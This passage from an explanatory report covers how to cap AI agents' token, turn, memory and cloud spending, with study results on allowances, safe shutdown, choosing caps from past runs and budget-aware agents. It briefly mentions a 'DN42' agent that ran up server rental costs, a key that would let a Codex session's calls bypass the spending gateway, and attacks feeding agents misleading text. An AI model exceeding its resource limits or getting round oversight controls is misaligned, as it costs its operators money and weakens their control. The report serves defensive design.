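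Chen and colleagues tested their system on 127 simulated customer-service tasks and compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no allowances. In normal conditions the allowances did almost no harm. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76 per cent of the tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent with allowances completed 86 per cent and the one without completed 83 per cent, a difference of about four tasks. Token use differed by less than 2 per cent.

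They then attacked both agents in three ways. The figures below are for Qwen and the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without limits | Tokens with limits | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four blocks of misleading text that stay in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One huge tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

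The large saving on the huge output may come more from the gateway's limit on the size of tool results than from the allowances. An operator could add that limit alone to almost any agent. The experiment compares the whole system with none of it, so it can't show how much each part contributes.

The false errors most resemble an accidental runaway, and the allowances saved only 5 per cent there. But Chen and colleagues sent at most four errors per task, after which the tools worked again. Both agents also had the same step limit and deadline, so even the agent without allowances couldn't run indefinitely. A corrupted record that caused an error every time would be a harder test, and the allowances would probably save much more.

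Without the recovery pool, the limited agent completed 21 to 31 per cent of its tasks across the three attacks, compared with 55 to 64 per cent with it.

The guarantee on total tokens holds only if all calls pass through the gateway, and the key in the Codex session's folder would have allowed calls to bypass it. The provider must also enforce the maximum reply length and report token use correctly. The business's records must show whether each subtask is complete, and somebody must know the subtasks before the work begins. A refund meets these conditions easily, but a coding agent may discover halfway through that the fault is in a different program, which makes the list of subtasks wrong.

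The ledger also counts only tokens, and a tool call that rents a server for $50 an hour uses none. The gateway limits the number and length of such calls but not their cost, so the ledger would have to count money as well to contain an agent like the DN42 one.

### Stopping without leaving servers running

When a governor refuses further calls, the agent may still have unsaved files and running servers that cost money. A safe stop saves the files first and then shuts down the servers.

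1. The governor refuses new calls and withdraws the agent's permission to create anything.
2. It lets short calls finish, cancels long ones and records what they cost.
3. It saves the context, the changed files and a list of completed steps outside the sandbox, so that a person or another agent can continue from there.
4. It ends the remaining processes and shuts down every server the run has rented.
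5. It asks the cloud provider what is still running under the run's name, and repeats the shutdown until the answer is nothing.

Withdrawing the permission comes first because other software may undo the shutdown. AWS warns that if a budget action stops a server in a group that expands automatically, the group restarts the server or rents a replacement. The budget action works only if a second action removes the group's permission to restart or replace servers.

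Stopping a task uses some of the budget, because summarizing the unfinished work takes one more model call and saved copies of disks incur storage charges. The governor therefore has to reserve a small amount that the agent can't spend.

The governor may also crash before it can shut anything down. To guard against that, it can set each server to switch itself off after an hour and extend the time only while the run is healthy. At the DN42 agent's rate, a crash would then cost no more than about $272.

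An operator who relies on a provider's automatic stop should check what it does to each kind of resource. AWS's optional control for the most expensive resources copies a virtual server's disks and then deletes the server. It stops a database, but AWS keeps charging for storage. The database restarts by itself after seven days, although AWS will stop it again if the limit is still at risk. For a customised AI model running on reserved capacity, AWS deletes both the capacity and the model, and the customer has to train the model again. If a project reaches its limit and nobody acts for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

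## What do limits cost in unfinished work, and can an agent learn to keep to them?

A cap that stops a runaway task also stops a hard one that needs more than the cap allows, even if the agent is making progress. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, 136 short Python programs with bugs to fix and ran each task four times. The model fixed the program in 73.5 per cent of runs with only a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, but in 53.5 per cent with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

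The cap also cut the tokens used per fixed program from 13,720 to 1,179, mostly by ending runs that would have failed anyway. A quarter of the uncapped runs (136) reached the ceiling. If each used close to 40,000 tokens, together they used more than five million, well over 90 per cent of the total. A cap of 5,000 tokens would have limited those runs to 680,000 and might have lost far fewer repairs than the actual cap did. On another set of 18 programs, success rates were 63, 71 and 82 per cent with caps of one, two and four attempts.

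### Solvable tasks that ran out of turns or tokens

Agents can also use up their allowance on tasks that could be finished within it. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed tasks from five kinds of simulated work. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Each task had a limit of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens, and the researchers had checked that every task was solvable within it. With GPT-4.1, resource exhaustion still caused five of the 11 failures in retail customer service and five of the six in customer relationship management, where the agent analysed a company's customer records.

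The CRM agents mainly ran out of tokens. To find the average handling time for cases, an agent first fetched the cases, sometimes more than 200, and then had to write out the whole list again as input for the tool that calculates averages. The retail agents ran out of turns because they had long exchanges with customers, looked up items repeatedly, and needed four to seven turns to fetch a customer's profile and orders.

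Song and colleagues changed the tools, not the agents. When an agent asked for the cases, the system also calculated the average and returned both. When it asked for a customer's profile, the system added the orders. This wastes some tokens if the agent doesn't need the extra data, but these steps nearly always follow one another. With these and other changes to the tools, exhaustion failures fell from five to two in CRM and from five to none in retail. In each group, three of the five tasks that had failed from exhaustion then ended correctly.

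The changes had the opposite effect in work with medical records, where exhaustion failures rose from none to four. The agents had previously stopped after reading only part of a patient's records. Once the tools showed them that there were more, they read on and ran out of tokens. Across all the work, the average cost with GPT-4.1 still fell by 17.4 per cent. An operator whose agents keep reaching a limit should therefore check the tools before raising it, since a higher limit would only let the waste continue.

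Newer tests set much looser limits. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives each task eight hours, and leading models rarely or never ran out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A limit that suits one model may be too tight for another, so operators have to recheck it when they change models.

### What a memory limit does to success

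Memory limits can also leave work unfinished, in a less obvious way. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks each time. The loosest setting had no limit. The strictest gave each container exactly the resources recommended for its task, and Kubernetes killed any container that used more memory.

| Resources allowed | Tasks that failed through infrastructure errors | Success rate, compared with the strictest setting |
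|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between the first two settings, errors fell by almost two-thirds but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents in the crashed containers had not been heading for a correct solution. Between the last two, errors fell by only 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory allowed methods that the tighter limit ruled out. In a statistics task, for example, some models began by installing several large data-analysis libraries, and the container ran out of memory before they wrote any code. Other models wrote the calculations with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

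An operator can't use the number of out-of-memory kills to measure how many successful runs a limit prevents. At the strictest setting, that number was too high because many of the killed runs would have failed anyway. At three times the recommended resources, it was too low because removing the limit increased successes by more than it reduced errors.

How much extra memory helps also depends on the task. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, five times as much memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing a certain amount of memory and setting a higher kill limit, with the two chosen so that scores don't measurably differ between them. This makes benchmark scores comparable, but an operator who mainly wants finished work might set the kill limit higher, because most of the gain came above the recommended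 limit.

### Choosing a limit from past runs

Expert estimates of a task's difficulty are little help in setting a cap. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7 per cent of tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Past runs are a better guide, and an operator can use them in three steps.

1. Run a sample of ordinary tasks under a cap so high that few runs reach it, and record what each run cost and whether it succeeded.
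2. For each cap under consideration, count the successful runs that cost more than the cap. Then recalculate the total bill as if every run above the cap had stopped there.
3. Divide the extra saving from a lower cap by the number of extra successes it loses, and compare the result with the value of a finished task.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 runs cost $5,500 and 820 of them succeed.

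| Cost of each run | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 700 | 630 |
| $3 | 200 | 140 |
| $8 | 50 | 30 |
| $20 | 40 | 19 |
| $300 | 10 | 1 |

The 95th percentile is $8, because 95 per cent of the runs cost that much or less, and the 99th is $20.

| Cap | Total cost | Saving | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,500 | – | – |
| $20 (99th percentile) | $2,700 | 51% | 1 (0.1%) |
| $8 (95th percentile) | $2,100 | 62% | 20 (2.4%) |
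| $3 (90th percentile) | $1,600 | 71% | 50 (6.1%) |

The $20 cap removes most of the waste and loses one success. Lowering it to $8 saves another $600 but loses 19 more successes, a saving of about $32 for each one lost. Lowering it again to $3 saves about $17 for each additional success lost. Of these three caps, $20 is best if a finished task is worth $50, $8 if it is worth $25, and $3 if it is worth $10.

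An operator can apply the same method to turns if cost data arrives too late. Kumar found that the number of turns accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the cost of coding runs, measured on a logarithmic scale. Gao and Peng studied turn limits of this kind in *More with Less* (2025). In one version, described in *EET* (2026), an agent starts with a limit at the 25th percentile of past runs and gets one extension, to the 50th, if it hasn't finished.

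Recorded runs are enough for this comparison because a cap doesn't affect what an agent does before reaching it, as long as the agent isn't told about it. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, therefore tested stopping rules on about 6,000 recorded coding runs. They compared each shortened run with its full version, so chance differences between runs mostly cancelled out. For one agent, they calculated that detecting a two-point change in success would take 56 tasks with recorded runs, compared with about 1,200 with new runs.

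The most expensive runs are rare, so a small sample can easily miss them. The chance that 100 runs include none from the top 1 per cent is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 per cent. With 300 runs it falls to 5 per cent.

A cap can also distort the records used to set the next one. If an operator sets the cap each quarter at the 95th percentile of the previous quarter's successful runs, each new cap cuts off the 5 per cent of remaining successes that use the most resources, and these are then missing from the next calculation. After four quarters, only 81 per cent of the original successes are left. Leaving a small random share of runs under a much higher cap avoids this distortion.

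Nabi and colleagues mention that when SWE-agent, a research coding agent, runs out of budget, it submits whatever edits it has made, so some stopped runs may still succeed. Restarting a run is usually a poor use of the remaining budget. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested restarting some coding runs after 20,000 tokens, chosen either at random or because a model predicted they would fail. Under a total cap of 75,000 tokens, letting the original runs continue solved more tasks and cost less than any of the 56 ways of restarting, because nearly all runs needed more tokens than a replacement had left.

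### Telling an agent its budget

An agent that is told its budget might plan its work to fit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google, tested this with agents that answer questions by searching the web and opening pages. A program called Budget Tracker first gave the agent advice on how to search with a large or small budget. After every tool call, it told the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained, and instructed it to make the best use of them. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The last column gives the cost per question divided by the share answered correctly.

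| Calls allowed per tool | Budget Tracker | Correct answers | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker and a cap of ten calls did as well as the one with 100 calls and no tracker, at 31.3 per cent lower cost. But when both agents had ten calls, the tracker raised spending from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. These agents tended to stop too early, using on average only about 14 of 100 permitted searches, and the tracker led them to continue. The saving came from the lower cap, and the tracker offset the loss of accuracy that the cap would have caused.

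Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from announcing a token budget. At the cap of 1,532 tokens, they told some agents the budget, told others nothing, and gave a third group an irrelevant sentence of similar length, saying that the task was one of a batch. The success rates were 57.9 per cent with the budget, 53.5 per cent with nothing and 60.7 per cent with the irrelevant sentence. Without the third group, the announcement would have appeared to help by 4.4 percentage points. A countdown after every turn did no better than an irrelevant line in the same place.

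Liu and colleagues' main comparison had no control with an irrelevant message, so some of their gain may have come from the extra text. The tasks differ too. An agent can count ten searches and plan them, but it can't easily count tokens, and an agent with two attempts at a repair has little to plan. Nabi and colleagues also tested only small open models, and larger ones may follow a budget better.

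Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature of several of the company's larger models that sets an advisory token budget for a whole task, including the model's reasoning and tool results. The model receives a running count of the tokens left and is supposed to set priorities and finish in good order as the budget runs down. The instructions in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) require more of the agent, which must state before each step how many tokens the step will use and is told afterwards how many it actually used.

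### Estimating needs and knowing when to stop

To keep to a budget, an agent also has to judge how much more it needs and whether it can still succeed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, on puzzles, web searches, software faults and managing a warehouse. They recorded each run without a budget, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to give a range for how much more it would need or declare the task impossible.

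In all four kinds of work, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On software faults, the true cost fell within the predicted range between 6.5 and 44.3 per cent of the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task as possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget.

Late warnings still have some value. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but also wrongly gave up most often. These figures leave out the tokens used in asking. Bai and colleagues found that some older models used more than twice as many tokens to predict a task's cost as to do the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6 per cent as many to predict the cost as to do the task.

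Agents are also poor at recognising that they have finished. When a coding agent's own tests first passed, Yang and colleagues asked whether it would submit its work. It agreed to submit in only 6 to 7 per cent of 439 cases, though its code was already correct in most of the others. An external rule that ended the run once the tests had passed twice on unchanged code cut the cost by 23 per cent and lowered the success rate by 1 percentage point.

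Training can teach an agent to follow that rule by itself. Yang and colleagues trained the model further on its own earlier runs, cut off where the rule would have stopped them. On new tasks, the trained model cost 30 per cent less to run. Its success rate fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points, though the tests couldn't rule out a fall of more than two. When the training runs were cut off at random points instead, the model gave up almost every time and solved only 2.2 per cent of tasks.

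Teaching an agent to estimate the resources it will need has proved harder. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on a puzzle called Sokoban, which raised its accuracy at predicting whether it would succeed from 25.5 per cent to about 90. But even after further training, the resources it still needed fell within its predicted range only 47 per cent of the time. When they moved trained models to a different kind of task, the models kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score.

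### Why the agent still needs an outside cap

Self-restraint lowers the average cost, but it doesn't limit the cost of the worst run. GPT-5.2 declared the task impossible at some point in 124 of its 215 failed runs, so the other 91 would have continued to the end. Suppose the ten $300 runs in the earlier example behaved the same way. About four would still cost $300 each, or $1,200 in total, while a $20 cap on each run would limit the total for all ten to $200.

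Similarly, the trained stopping rule ends a run after tests have passed, so it doesn't help with an agent whose tests never pass, such as one stuck on a corrupted record. The memory requests that agents make to AgentCgroup would also be only as reliable as the agents' own estimates, whereas progress-based budgets depend on outside records of finished work.

Self-restraint also can't end a retry loop in ordinary program code, and a token countdown misses rented servers and scripts that use another key.

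Anthropic provides an enforced cap alongside its advisory budget. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains that the platform adds up the token cost of every thread in a session and pauses the session at the limit, which the operator can then raise. The two work best when the advisory budget is lower than the cap. If the budget is $16 and the cap is $20, an agent that keeps to its budget has $4 left to summarise unfinished work, and one that ignores it is paused at $20.
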